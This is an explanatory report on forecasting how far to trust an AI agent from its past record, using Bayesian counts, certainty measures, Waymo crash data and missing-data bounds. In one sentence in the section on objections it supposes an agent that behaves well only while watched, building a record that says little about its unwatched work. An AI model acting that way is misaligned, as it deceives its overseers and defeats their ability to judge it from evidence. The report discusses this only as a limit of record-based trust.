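# Estimating how far to trust an AI system from feedback on its past performance, when that feedback is sparse or ambiguous

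## Trust as a forecast of performance

Trust estimation means working out, from an automated system's past performance, how far someone should rely on it for the next task. The system, here called an "agent", may be an autopilot, a robot or an AI model that does work on a person's behalf. The evidence is performance feedback, which is any information a person receives after a task about whether, or how well, the agent did it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the research back to the 1980s, when users of early computer decision aids tended to follow the machine's advice even when it was plainly wrong.

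Suppose an office manager has given an AI agent nine supplier contracts to summarise and must decide whether to give it a tenth. She has seen four summaries. A colleague corrected two of these before they reached her, and she does not know whether he fixed a wrong payment date or only a comma. The other five went straight into a shared folder that she has never opened. If the two summaries she saw uncorrected were sound, the agent may have produced anywhere from two to nine sound summaries.

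### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the field uses a definition by two engineers, John Lee and Katrina See. Their *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance, which means using the agent's output or delegating a task to it, is a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it is not worth the effort.

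People may also rely on an AI more than they trust it. *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022), a chapter in a National Academies report on human-AI teams, quotes Erin Chiou and John Lee's 2021 point that it can be sensible to rely on an AI that does a job worse than a person would, if doing so frees the person for something more important. The office manager might hand over the tenth contract because she has a board meeting. *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020) cites experiments in which people relied on automation less when the stakes rose, although their trust in it had not changed. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) concludes that trust and reliance generally rise together but that the strength of the link varies widely. How often someone uses an agent is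 therefore an unreliable guide to what they expect of it.

Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability, and they write "trustworthiness" under capability. Calibration is the match between trust and capability. If an agent gets eight summaries in ten right, a well-calibrated user expects about that rate, so one bad summary does not show that her trust was misplaced.

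Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is poor when a large change in the agent's capability hardly changes the person's trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. It matters to the manager if the tenth document is an eighty-page lease, because the agent's performance on nine short supply contracts is weak evidence of how it will handle leases.

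Treating trust as a forecast narrows Lee and See's definition somewhat. In their scheme, a forecast would be one of the beliefs that trust is based on, and trust would also include feeling. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, instead define trust itself as a belief that the other party will act in a way that reduces one's risk. They chose the word "belief" because a belief can be used to calculate how likely each of the other party's possible actions is. A forecast of performance is this kind of belief, a stated chance that the agent will do the next task properly.

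### The costs of trusting too much and too little

Over-trust is trust that exceeds what the agent can do. Lee and See cite an Airbus A320 whose pilots left the autopilot engaged as it flew the plane into a crash, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours with a faulty navigation system before it ran aground. Hussein and colleagues add the case of a Tesla driver who died in March 2018 when his car, on autopilot, accelerated into a concrete barrier. According to Tesla, he had enough time to intervene.

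Under-trust does less visible harm. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Such losses are hard to count, and those who estimate them may have a stake in the result. Hussein and colleagues, for example, repeat Tesla's estimate that about 900,000 lives would be lost if the public rejected autopilot.

For the office manager, over-trust might mean missing a payment date and triggering a penalty clause, while under-trust might mean spending an hour reading a contract that the agent had already summarised correctly. These errors are not equally serious, and how serious each one is varies from office to office. Two people with the same forecast can reasonably make opposite decisions, because the forecast gives only the probability that the agent is right.

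Good calibration also does not guarantee a good result. Chiou and Lee, in the passage that the National Academies reproduce, point to conflicting experimental results and conclude that calibration alone is not enough for superior performance. They argue that calibration makes no difference when the person and the machine have the same strengths and weaknesses. If the manager misreads the same clauses as the agent, she gains nothing from knowing exactly when to take the work back.

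### How much people trust an agent, and how much they should

A researcher can answer the descriptive question of how much the manager trusts the agent by asking her or watching what she does. How much she should trust it is a prescriptive question, and the answer depends on the agent and the evidence about it.

Most computational models of trust describe how much people trust a system, rather than how much they should. Hussein and colleagues note that modellers usually test their models by how well they reproduce people's trust ratings and rates of reliance. *CRiDiT* (2026), a software testbed for trust calibration, is one example. It first estimates a user's trust by averaging their questionnaire answers on a seven-point scale, then keeps a running count of the recommendations they accept and reject. The output is an opinion on the proposition that the system is trustworthy, but this part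 of the calculation uses no information about whether the recommendations were right. Accepting a recommendation out of fatigue raises the estimate as much as accepting it after careful checking. The developers also did not reverse the scores for questionnaire items on privacy concern and risk aversion, so a more worried user starts with a higher trust score.

Descriptive trust can still indicate performance. Hussein and colleagues describe an experiment by Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek in which a person supervised a drone as it followed the edge of a stretch of terrain. When the software estimated that the supervisor's trust had dropped, it changed the drone's settings, and the drone performed significantly better than one with fixed settings. The method works only to the extent that the supervisor can see what the drone is doing.

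A prescriptive trust estimate is a number for how far someone should trust the agent, computed from its past performance using the rules of probability. The literature has no settled name for this. Wagner and colleagues use the word "prescriptive", but for a framework that a robot could run to identify who is trusting it and whom it should trust.

The term "appropriate trust" is more common and used more loosely. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found several incompatible definitions of it. They call trust appropriate when a person's belief about the agent's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. One paper in their table instead measures the share of tasks on which participants followed the model when it was right or overrode it when it was wrong. The two approaches can give quite different results. If a user knows that an agent is right 80% of the time but can't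 tell which answers are wrong, and she follows it every time, her trust is appropriate under the first definition, but she scores 80% on the second measure.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It compares people's results with the payoff that a rational decision-maker would expect on the same task. It then separates the shortfall due to relying too much or too little overall from the shortfall due to failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. This benchmark assumes that the payoffs are known, which a forecast doesn't require.

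*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted if the agent's trustworthiness caused it, so that a change in trustworthiness would in principle change the trust. A user can therefore have unwarranted trust in a good model, for instance because they like the interface. Mehrotra and colleagues accept that trust can then be appropriate without being warranted, as when a shopper trusts an online shop because the site looks polished. They also note that another paper uses "warranted" to mean that real and perceived capability match, which most people call calibrated trust.

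In forecasting, trust is rational when it equals the best forecast the available evidence supports. Rational trust can still be wrong. If the four summaries the manager saw happened to be the four best, and she had no reason to suspect it, a high forecast would be rational but too high. A colleague who guessed the true figure from the colour of the logo would have appropriate trust, as Mehrotra and colleagues define it, but no good reason for it. The manager can apply the rational standard now, using the evidence she has. The other standards compare trust with the agent's actual reliability, which she is still trying to find out.

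### Objections to treating trust as a forecast

Many researchers think that treating trust as a forecast of performance leaves out most of what trust is. A widely used 1995 model by the organisational scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman gives trustworthiness three components: ability (competence in a given domain), integrity (adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts) and benevolence (goodwill towards that person). *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) infers from this model that a deficiency in any one of the three can weaken trust. Success rates are mainly evidence of ability. *Contextual Trust* (2023) makes a related philosophical objection, that economists' "expected outcome" models cannot account for trust that involves no reasoning, such as an infant's trust in its caretakers.

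Drawing on Chiou and Lee, the National Academies committee describes trust in teams as growing out of repeated dealings between two parties who depend on each other. The parties show that trust by cooperating, especially when one gives something up for the other. Reputation, gossip and goals also affect trust. The committee thinks researchers too readily assume that goals are shared, and one of its examples is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. However often an AI system succeeds, its human partner might still distrust it because it acts on a wider range of information than the partner has and so appears to be pursuing a different goal.

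The relational view's objection is fair, because a performance forecast covers only the competence part of trust. Hussein and colleagues say that their performance-centred view assumes no deception or security breach from the machine. That is a substantial assumption, since an agent that behaves well only while someone is watching can build up an excellent record that predicts little about its unwatched work. Under that assumption, though, the forecast can be computed, while so far the relational theory mostly cannot. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, including Chiou, observe that the theory remains conceptual and requires a description of the goal environment, which varies widely, and that few empirical papers have tried to build models on it. Some of what the relational view emphasises can also be used as evidence in a forecast. For example, an agent's reputation is a reason to expect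 more or less of it before it has done any work.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a different and broader objection. They argue that calibration presupposes someone who can judge whether the agent's output was correct, a stable standard, and a fixed list of goals and options. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures her head. It is unclear whether the advice was good. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for "small-world" problems, which meet its requirements. But many real decisions are "large-world", with goals that are partly unknown or that change along the way, sometimes under the influence of the AI itself.

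They make the same argument against the framework of Guo and colleagues, which they think works only once the decision problem is settled. This seems right, and it means that someone has to define success before anyone can count successes in a record and draw conclusions from them. The manager can do this for payment dates, but perhaps not for "a summary that brings out what matters".

### How feedback falls short

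Even when success is well defined, a system's performance record is seldom easy to interpret. Guo and Yang's trust model, in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), assumes a simple case in which the robot's ability stays constant, each task ends in success or failure, and the person learns the result at once. They list all three assumptions as limitations.

Often there are too few outcomes to support a forecast. A family that has hired a babysitter twice without incident knows little more about her than it did before the first evening.

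Other outcomes occur without anyone seeing them. A spam filter that deletes a job offer doesn't notify its owner, so the owner's count of its mistakes leaves out the worst ones, and people calibrate poorly without feedback. Trust makes this worse, because a good early record leads to less checking and so to less evidence about later performance. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that measured trust as a drop in costly checking. The more capable AI models checked a teammate with a good record roughly 60 to 85% less than copies of themselves that had no memory of it.

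Some results come late. A roof repaired in June isn't properly tested until November, and by then the householder may have hired the same roofer again. Feedback is called sparse when, as in all these cases, too few results are known to estimate the agent's reliability precisely.

Ambiguous feedback is a separate problem, in which the result is clear but has more than one possible explanation. If two people cook a dinner and the sauce curdles, the guests can't tell which cook caused it, or whether the cream was already off. The manager has the same problem with the two corrected summaries, because what she read was partly the agent's work and partly her colleague's.

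The person marking the work may also be wrong. A teacher whose answer key has a misprint will mark down the pupils who got that question right. Similarly, the manager's colleague may have made one of his two corrections to a summary that had no mistake.

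## From a record of outcomes to a trust estimate

Suppose for now that feedback has none of these defects. The manager sees every outcome soon after the task, someone grades it accurately, and each result is the agent's own work. Her record is then just the number of successes, c, and the number of failures, f. She can combine these counts with what she had reason to believe beforehand to work out the chance that the next task succeeds.

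### Counting successes and failures

Let θ be the agent's reliability, the share of tasks it would get right over a very long run. The manager does not know θ, but she can draw a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is higher where a value seems more plausible. The usual choice is a Beta distribution, whose height at θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), where the constants a and b set its shape. Its average is a / (a + b). A prior is the belief someone holds before seeing any outcomes. With a = b = 1 the curve is flat, so every reliability is equally plausible, and this is called the uniform prior.

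If θ stays the same and one task's outcome does not affect another's, any particular sequence of c successes and f failures has probability θ^c × (1−θ)^f. By Bayes' theorem, the manager multiplies her prior curve by this quantity and rescales the result. The exponents add, so the new curve is also a Beta distribution, with parameters a + c and b + f. The chance that the next task succeeds is the mean of this new distribution.

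The result is easier to read with two other symbols. Write m for the prior mean, a / (a + b), and S for the prior strength, a + b. Then:

forecast = (S × m + c) / (S + c + f)

The prior strength, S, works like a number of imaginary tasks that the manager has already watched. Her forecast is a weighted average of her prior mean and the observed success rate, which have equal weight once she has watched S real tasks.

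With nine successes in ten and a uniform prior (m = 0.5, S = 2), the forecast is (1 + 9) / 12, or 0.83. The middle 95% of the curve runs from about 0.59 to 0.98. The table compares this with a longer record and with a strong, favourable prior, equivalent to 95 earlier successes and 5 failures.

| Prior | Record | Forecast | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (m = 0.5, S = 2) | 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
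| Uniform (m = 0.5, S = 2) | 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Favourable (m = 0.95, S = 100) | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Favourable (m = 0.95, S = 100) | 5 of 10 | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.96 |

The last row shows the danger of a strong prior. An agent that has failed half its tasks still gets a forecast of 0.91, and the manager would have to watch 50 tasks at that failure rate before the forecast fell to 0.80. A strong prior is reasonable if it comes from a hundred comparable tasks that someone checked, but if it comes from a sales presentation, the interval is narrower than the evidence justifies.

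The manager herself has far less evidence. If she counts only the two summaries that reached her uncorrected, and both were sound, a uniform prior gives a 0.75 chance that the next one will be sound, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.99 for the underlying rate of sound summaries.

Bergstra and Burgess (2006), in *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises*, doubt such estimates because people are free to choose their own priors. They define trust much as this report does, as the expectation that an agent will keep a particular promise, but argue that there is normally too little evidence to estimate reliability properly, so any figure depends on parameters that each person chooses. For ten outcomes they are largely right, as the table shows, but the objection weakens as the record grows. After 900 successes in 1,000 tasks, both priors in the table give a forecast of 0.90.

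### How much evidence lies behind the number

A manager may forecast 0.5 because 100 of the 200 tasks she has seen went well, or because she has seen no tasks. To distinguish these cases, Wang, Hang and Singh (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, describe trust with two numbers, a probability and a certainty, using a certainty measure from earlier work by Wang and Singh.

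Their measure starts from the flat curve, which has a height of 1 everywhere and represents knowing nothing. Evidence piles the curve up over some values of θ and lowers it over others. Certainty is the area of the part that rises above the flat line, or in symbols ½ ∫ |f(θ) − 1| dθ, where f(θ) is the height of the curve after the evidence. It is 0 with no evidence and approaches 1 as the curve narrows to a spike. A single outcome, good or bad, gives 0.25. (Wang and colleagues print 0.99 for a hundred failures in a row, but their formula gives about 0.95.)

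The formula gives a certainty of 0.60 for the table's record of nine successes in ten and 0.84 for ninety in a hundred. Certainty also falls when the outcomes conflict. For ten outcomes, it is 0.72 if all are successes and 0.45 if they are evenly split. Their work builds on that of Audun Jøsang, who had used a simpler measure, the number of outcomes n divided by n + 2. That measure gives 0.83 for any ten outcomes, regardless of how many are successes.

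Reporting one of the two measures matters more than which one is chosen. Wang and colleagues use the observed success rate as their probability, with no prior to pull it towards the middle. Two sound summaries out of two would therefore give the manager a probability of 1.0, which is misleading unless the certainty of 0.38 is reported with it.

The best-known practical use of the uniform-prior formula is in online markets. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed using it to rate traders. With r units of positive feedback and s units of negative feedback, the forecast probability that a trader's next transaction will be good is (r + 1) / (r + s + 2). Seven good transactions and one bad one give 0.8. A buyer who was half satisfied can enter 0.5 as positive and 0.5 as negative. The system can also give large sales more weight than small ones, to keep traders from building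 a reputation on small sales alone.

Reports from several people can be added together in any order, provided they are independent. If two colleagues tell the manager about the same botched lease, she must count it only once.

Jøsang and Ismail also scale down reports from people whose reliability is in doubt. They convert each record into three weights that sum to 1: belief r / (r + s + 2), disbelief s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty 2 / (r + s + 2). They then multiply the belief and disbelief in a report by the belief in the person who made it, and the remainder counts as uncertainty. Suppose a colleague has made eight reports to the manager, all accurate, so the belief in him is 0.8. He now reports nine good summaries and one bad one. After scaling, his ten outcomes count as 3.6 good and 0.4 bad, and the forecast drops from 0.83 to 0.77.

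It is not obvious whose reliability should go into that calculation. In *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, Klos and La Poutré (2004) left the scaling out of their version because being good at a task is different from being good at judging others who do it.

### Records with no failures

A perfect record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose an agent has completed 30 tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate were q, the probability of this record would be (1 − q)^30, which falls to 5% when q is about 9.5%. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks approximates this bound, and here gives 10%.

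With a uniform prior and 30 successes in 30 tasks, the chance that the next task succeeds is 31/32, or 97%. The chance that the next 30 all succeed is only 31/61, or 51%, which is the average of θ^30 over the updated curve. For a 95% chance of 30 more successes in a row, the agent would need to have completed 569 tasks without a failure.

When no failures have been observed, the prior also determines much of the estimated failure rate. After 30 tasks without a failure, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 3.1%, while a prior with a mean success rate of 0.99 and strength 100 gives 0.8%.

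Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, reduces this freedom. The assessor states only what she can defend, then uses the least favourable prior that fits the statement. Suppose the manager is 90% sure that the agent fails at most 1% of the time, and claims nothing more. Before any tasks, the least favourable prior puts 0.9 on a failure rate of exactly 1% and 0.1 on an agent that always fails, so the chance that it fails the next task could be as high as 10.9%. Thirty tasks without a failure nearly rule out an agent that bad, so the least favourable prior now puts the 0.1 on a failure rate of about 4%, and the worst-case forecast of failure falls to 1.1%.

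It can never fall below 1%, however long the agent runs without failing, because her statement doesn't rule out an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time. To claim more, she would need prior grounds for a lower rate. This limitation is useful because it separates what the record supports from what she assumes.

### Driverless cars

Driving records are measured in miles, and the most serious events are very rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the argument used for the 30 clean tasks, the required distance is 3.0 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need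 more than twelve years to cover it. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would take nearly a hundred deaths and some 8.8 billion miles.

Driverless cars have since driven enough miles to make road mileage useful evidence, which once seemed impractical. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The company estimates that this amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 180 when human drivers would have had about 1,020. With that many crashes, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

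Crashes with a serious injury or a death are rarer, at 0.01 per million miles for Waymo's cars against 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo counts 55 fewer than expected at the human rate, so its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 58. With only three events, the 95% interval for the expected number of Waymo crashes runs from 0.6 to 8.8, but even 8.8 is far below 58. A few events can be enough to show that one rate is lower than another, even when the rate itself is uncertain by a factor of ten.

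These are the company's own figures, and they depend heavily on the human baseline. Waymo adjusts that baseline for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the injury rate for human drivers because an estimated 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to the police. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body of American car insurers, provides an outside check. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles, with 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. The crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81% below, close to Waymo's own 82%.

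The results by city are less consistent. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures count different kinds of crash over different periods, and the choice of baseline may explain part of the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', based on a small sample. Waymo's longer record for the city shows 84% fewer injury crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that IIHS also complained that the country's patchwork of reporting rules makes accurate comparison difficult.

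The record is still too short to judge the death rate. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the 95% standard requires. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report, found one death involving a Waymo car in federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car whose driver fled.

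The counts for human drivers and for Waymo don't depend on who was at fault. If Waymo's record contained only one death, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate for human drivers. That national rate is also a poor baseline for city streets. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), from the French technology news site Clubic, notes that the company has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

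We can probably infer how well the vehicles avoid fatal crashes from how well they avoid injury crashes, but only if we assume that whatever prevents injury crashes also prevents fatal ones. The vehicles have not yet driven enough miles to confirm that assumption.

### When the agent or its tasks change

All of these calculations assume that future tasks resemble past ones. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with no appreciable snow. The same news report says that in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites, a problem that millions of miles on city streets had evidently not ruled out.

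The assumption can also fail because someone exploits it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. Their earlier sales were a poor guide to what they would do when there was much more money to gain.

A forgetting factor is the simplest response to an agent that changes over time. Each time a new outcome arrives, the manager multiplies her older counts by a number λ between 0 and 1. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with λ = 0.5. After five successes, the ordinary formula gives a forecast of 0.86 and the discounted one gives 0.75. If the sixth task fails, the ordinary forecast falls to 0.75, while the discounted one falls to just under 0.5 because the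 five successes together now count for slightly less than the one failure.

Forgetting also caps the total weight of the outcomes at 1 / (1 − λ), however long the record. The cap is two outcomes for λ = 0.5 and ten for λ = 0.9. With a uniform prior and λ = 0.9, the forecast for an agent that never fails can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 92% of the time requires a much longer memory. For a car, where deaths are tens of millions of miles apart, a short memory would erase all the evidence.

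ElSalamouny and colleagues worked out the estimation error for an agent that switches between hidden states, each with its own success rate. If the agent almost never switches, it is best to forget nothing. In their four-state example the same is true if the agent switches more often than it stays put, because the long-run average then predicts the next task better than the last few outcomes do. Forgetting helps in between, when the agent stays in one state for a while and then moves to another. But the manager rarely knows which kind of agent she has. Wang and colleagues try to avoid choosing λ by hand with a method that compares the agent's past record with its recent behaviour and gives the history less weight when the two differ.

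Keeping a separate record for each kind of task accounts for differences between them. Klos and La Poutré have each agent keep one count for every other agent and every kind of information it supplies, and Bergstra and Burgess measure trust separately for each type of promise. Each record is then shorter, so its interval is wider. Suppose the manager's agent has handled 30 documents and got 27 right. One combined record gives an interval of about 0.74 to 0.96. If the documents were ten contracts, ten leases and ten letters, with nine right in each group, three separate records each give 0.59 to 0.98.

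A compromise is to use the combined record as a weak prior for each new kind of task. The manager might start her record for leases with a mean of 0.875, taken from her other documents, and a strength of only 4. If the agent then gets two of its first four leases right, the forecast for leases is 0.69. The other documents still affect the forecast, but a few leases can outweigh them.

Software updates raise the same problem more abruptly, since the agent may change overnight while keeping its name. Suppose an agent with 90 successes in 100 tasks is updated and then gets seven of the next ten right. If the manager ignores the update, her forecast is 0.875. If she discards the old record and starts again from a uniform prior, it is 0.67. If she keeps the old forecast but gives it the weight of only ten tasks, it is 0.80. The best choice depends on how much the update changed the agent, which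 a version number doesn't reliably show.

For driverless cars, a full reset would discard much of the evidence, but what remained could still be enough for some comparisons. Waymo approves each software release separately, so its total combines the records of many releases. According to Clubic, about 50 million of the miles date from after March 2026. If an analyst counted only those, human drivers would still have had nearly 190 injury crashes over the same distance, enough for a firm comparison. If Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in those three months, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.06 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.21. Human drivers would have had only about half a death over that distance, so the analyst would have almost no evidence about deaths.

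### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose the manager gains G if she relies on the agent and it is right, and loses L if it is wrong, both compared with doing the work herself without error. If p is the forecast probability that the agent is right, her average gain from relying on it is p × G − (1 − p) × L, which is positive when p is greater than L / (G + L).

Suppose a correct summary saves her an hour and a wrong one loses her six hours in total. The threshold is then 6/7, or about 0.857. Nine successes in ten give a forecast of 0.83, which is below the threshold, while ninety in a hundred give a forecast of 0.89, which is above it, even though the observed success rate is the same.

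The manager makes mistakes too, which that calculation ignores. If she would get a summary right with probability q, she should rely on the agent when p is greater than q − k/D, where k is the labour she saves and D is the full loss from a wrong summary. In this example k is one hour and D is seven, the six hours of net loss plus the hour she saved. If she is right 95% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.81, and the agent with nine successes in ten is now worth using. Many arguments about whether an AI system is good enough depend on this comparison, but often nobody has measured q.

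People may rely on an agent too much or too little because they misjudge its accuracy or because they make a poor decision given what they believe. Suppose the evidence supports an 83% chance that the agent is right, and the threshold for relying on it is 81%. A manager who puts the chance at 60% and does the work herself has a wrong belief but decides sensibly given that belief. Another manager accepts the 83% figure but still rereads every contract, which is the wrong decision given her correct belief. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates these two problems because they need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the system has been may correct a mistaken belief, but it does little for someone who already knows the figure and lacks a reason to act on it. Better incentives may work for that person.

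The framework also measures the loss from these mistakes. Its lower reference point is the result of always following either the person or the AI, whichever is better overall. The upper one is the result of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and makes the best choice between the two. To separate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases, the framework uses another ideal decision-maker. When the person and the AI disagree, this one follows the AI as often as the real person did, but in the best-chosen cases.

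Suppose the manager and the agent disagree 100 times, half over short contracts and half over leases. The agent is right in 90% of the contract disputes and 30% of the lease disputes, and she is right in the rest. Always following the agent gives 60 correct answers. Following the agent on contracts and her own judgment on leases gives 80, which is 20 more. If she follows the agent 70 times, on 40 contracts and 30 leases, she also gets 60.

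An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the agent 70 times would get 72 right. So 8 of the 20 lost answers come from relying on the agent too often, and the other 12 from relying on it in the wrong cases. The second loss could reflect a mistaken belief, such as that the agent is as good at leases as at contracts. To distinguish mistaken beliefs from poor decisions, a researcher has to ask people to forecast the agent's performance as well as observe what they do.

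### When uncertainty matters as well

If gains and losses simply add together, a decision about a single task depends only on the mean. A forecast of 0.83 should lead to the same choice whether it is based on ten tasks or six hundred.

This changes when the manager can get more feedback. Suppose one agent has 9 successes in 10 attempts and another has 499 in 598. Both have a forecast of 0.833, which is below the threshold of 0.857, so she should use neither for now. Before she gives up on them, she could have ten more summaries from each checked against her own.

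For the agent with the short record, nine correct summaries out of ten would raise the forecast to 0.86, and ten would raise it to 0.91. Both are above the threshold, and there is a 54% chance of one or the other. Given how much she would then gain, the check is worth about 0.11 hours per later contract, or about 22 hours over the next 200. For the agent with the long record, even ten correct summaries would raise the forecast only to 0.836, which is below the threshold, so the check is worth nothing.

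Wang and colleagues suggest using low certainty to filter out agents about which too little is known. This is prudent for a single transaction with a stranger, but it can be a mistake as a general policy, because the little-known agents are the ones worth testing, and an agent that no one uses never builds a record. It is often more sensible to give such an agent a small trial in which a failure would do little damage.

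Uncertainty also matters when someone commits to many tasks at once. The agent with 30 clean tasks has a forecast of 31/32. If that were known to be its exact reliability, the chance of five or more failures in the next 30 tasks would be about 0.2%. Because its true reliability may be lower, the chance is 2.4%. The chance of another perfect run is also higher, 51% instead of 39%, because the agent may be better than the forecast. A business that could absorb one or two bad contracts but not five should look at the whole curve before it hands over all 30.

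## When outcomes are missing, late or selectively seen

The calculations so far assume that the manager sees every outcome soon after the task. In most offices she won't, and how outcomes go missing can matter more than how many do. Suppose the agent has summarised 100 contracts, and she has checked 20 and found 18 of them right. If she picked the 20 at random, 0.90 is a fair estimate for all 100, but if the agent's developer picked them, she learns very little about the other 80.

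### How outcomes go missing

Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme that Donald Rubin published in 1976. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains it with a weighing scale. If the scale's batteries run out, some weights go unrecorded by chance alone, and the recorded ones are still a fair sample. Rubin called this "missing completely at random".

If the scale fails more often on a soft surface, anyone who knows which surface each object was weighed on can correct for the gaps. Such data are called "missing at random", a confusing term because the gaps are random only within each type of surface. If the scale also fails more often under heavy objects, the weight itself affects whether it gets recorded, and no one can detect the problem from the recorded weights alone. These data are called "missing not at random".

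The manager's outcomes are missing completely at random if she decides which summaries to open by tossing a coin. Whether an outcome is missing depends on the type of task if she opens more leases than letters, and on the outcome itself if she hears about a summary only when someone complains. All three cases can produce the same counts of successes and failures, so she has to find out how she came to learn of each outcome.

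Researchers disagree about which case to assume. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes "missing at random" as the usual starting point of modern methods and more realistic than assuming that data go missing purely by chance. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption is rarely credible for non-experimental data. His caution applies to agents' records because people usually check a piece of work for a reason, such as an odd-looking result or a call from a client, and both are more likely when the work is wrong.

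### Assuming nothing about the missing outcomes

Manski himself starts by assuming nothing about the outcomes nobody saw. The agent got 18 of the 100 summaries right if all 80 unchecked ones were wrong, and 98 if all 80 were right, so its accuracy on those contracts lies between 0.18 and 0.98.

The width of this range, 0.80, equals the share of outcomes that are missing. A longer record with the same share missing doesn't narrow it. With 1,000 summaries, 200 checked and 180 right, the range is still 0.18 to 0.98. To narrow it, the manager has to check a larger share of the summaries. If she had checked 80 of the 100 and found 72 right, the range would be 0.72 to 0.92.

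The statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations like this in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. A range of 0.18 to 0.98 can still guide a decision, though. In the earlier example, a correct summary saved the manager one hour and a wrong one lost her six. Refusing to use the agent would therefore forgo an average of 0.86 hours per contract if its accuracy is 0.98, while relying on it would lose an average of 4.74 hours per contract if its accuracy is 0.18.

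Manski favours the "minimax regret" rule, which picks the option whose worst shortfall from the best choice is smallest. If she must give the agent all of the contracts or none, the choice under this rule is none. If she can split the work, the choice is to give the agent about 15% of the contracts, which limits the worst shortfall to 0.73 hours per contract and also produces some evidence.

A modest assumption can narrow the range. Manski imagines three clinicians whose incomplete records put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the three groups of patients have the same chance of survival, only values from 0.5 to 0.6 fit all three records. Three managers who each check part of an agent's work could combine their ranges in the same way, provided they give it similar work. If one of them gives it only leases, the combined range may be wrong even though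 it is narrow.

### Correcting for the mix of tasks

When the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the type of task, the manager can reweight the outcomes she has seen. Suppose 80 of the 100 contracts are easy and 20 are hard. She checks 4 easy ones, all of them right, and 16 hard ones, of which 8 are right. Her raw success rate is 12 out of 20, or 0.60, but it is low mainly because she checked more hard contracts than easy ones. Weighting the success rate for each type by that type's share of the contracts gives 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.90.

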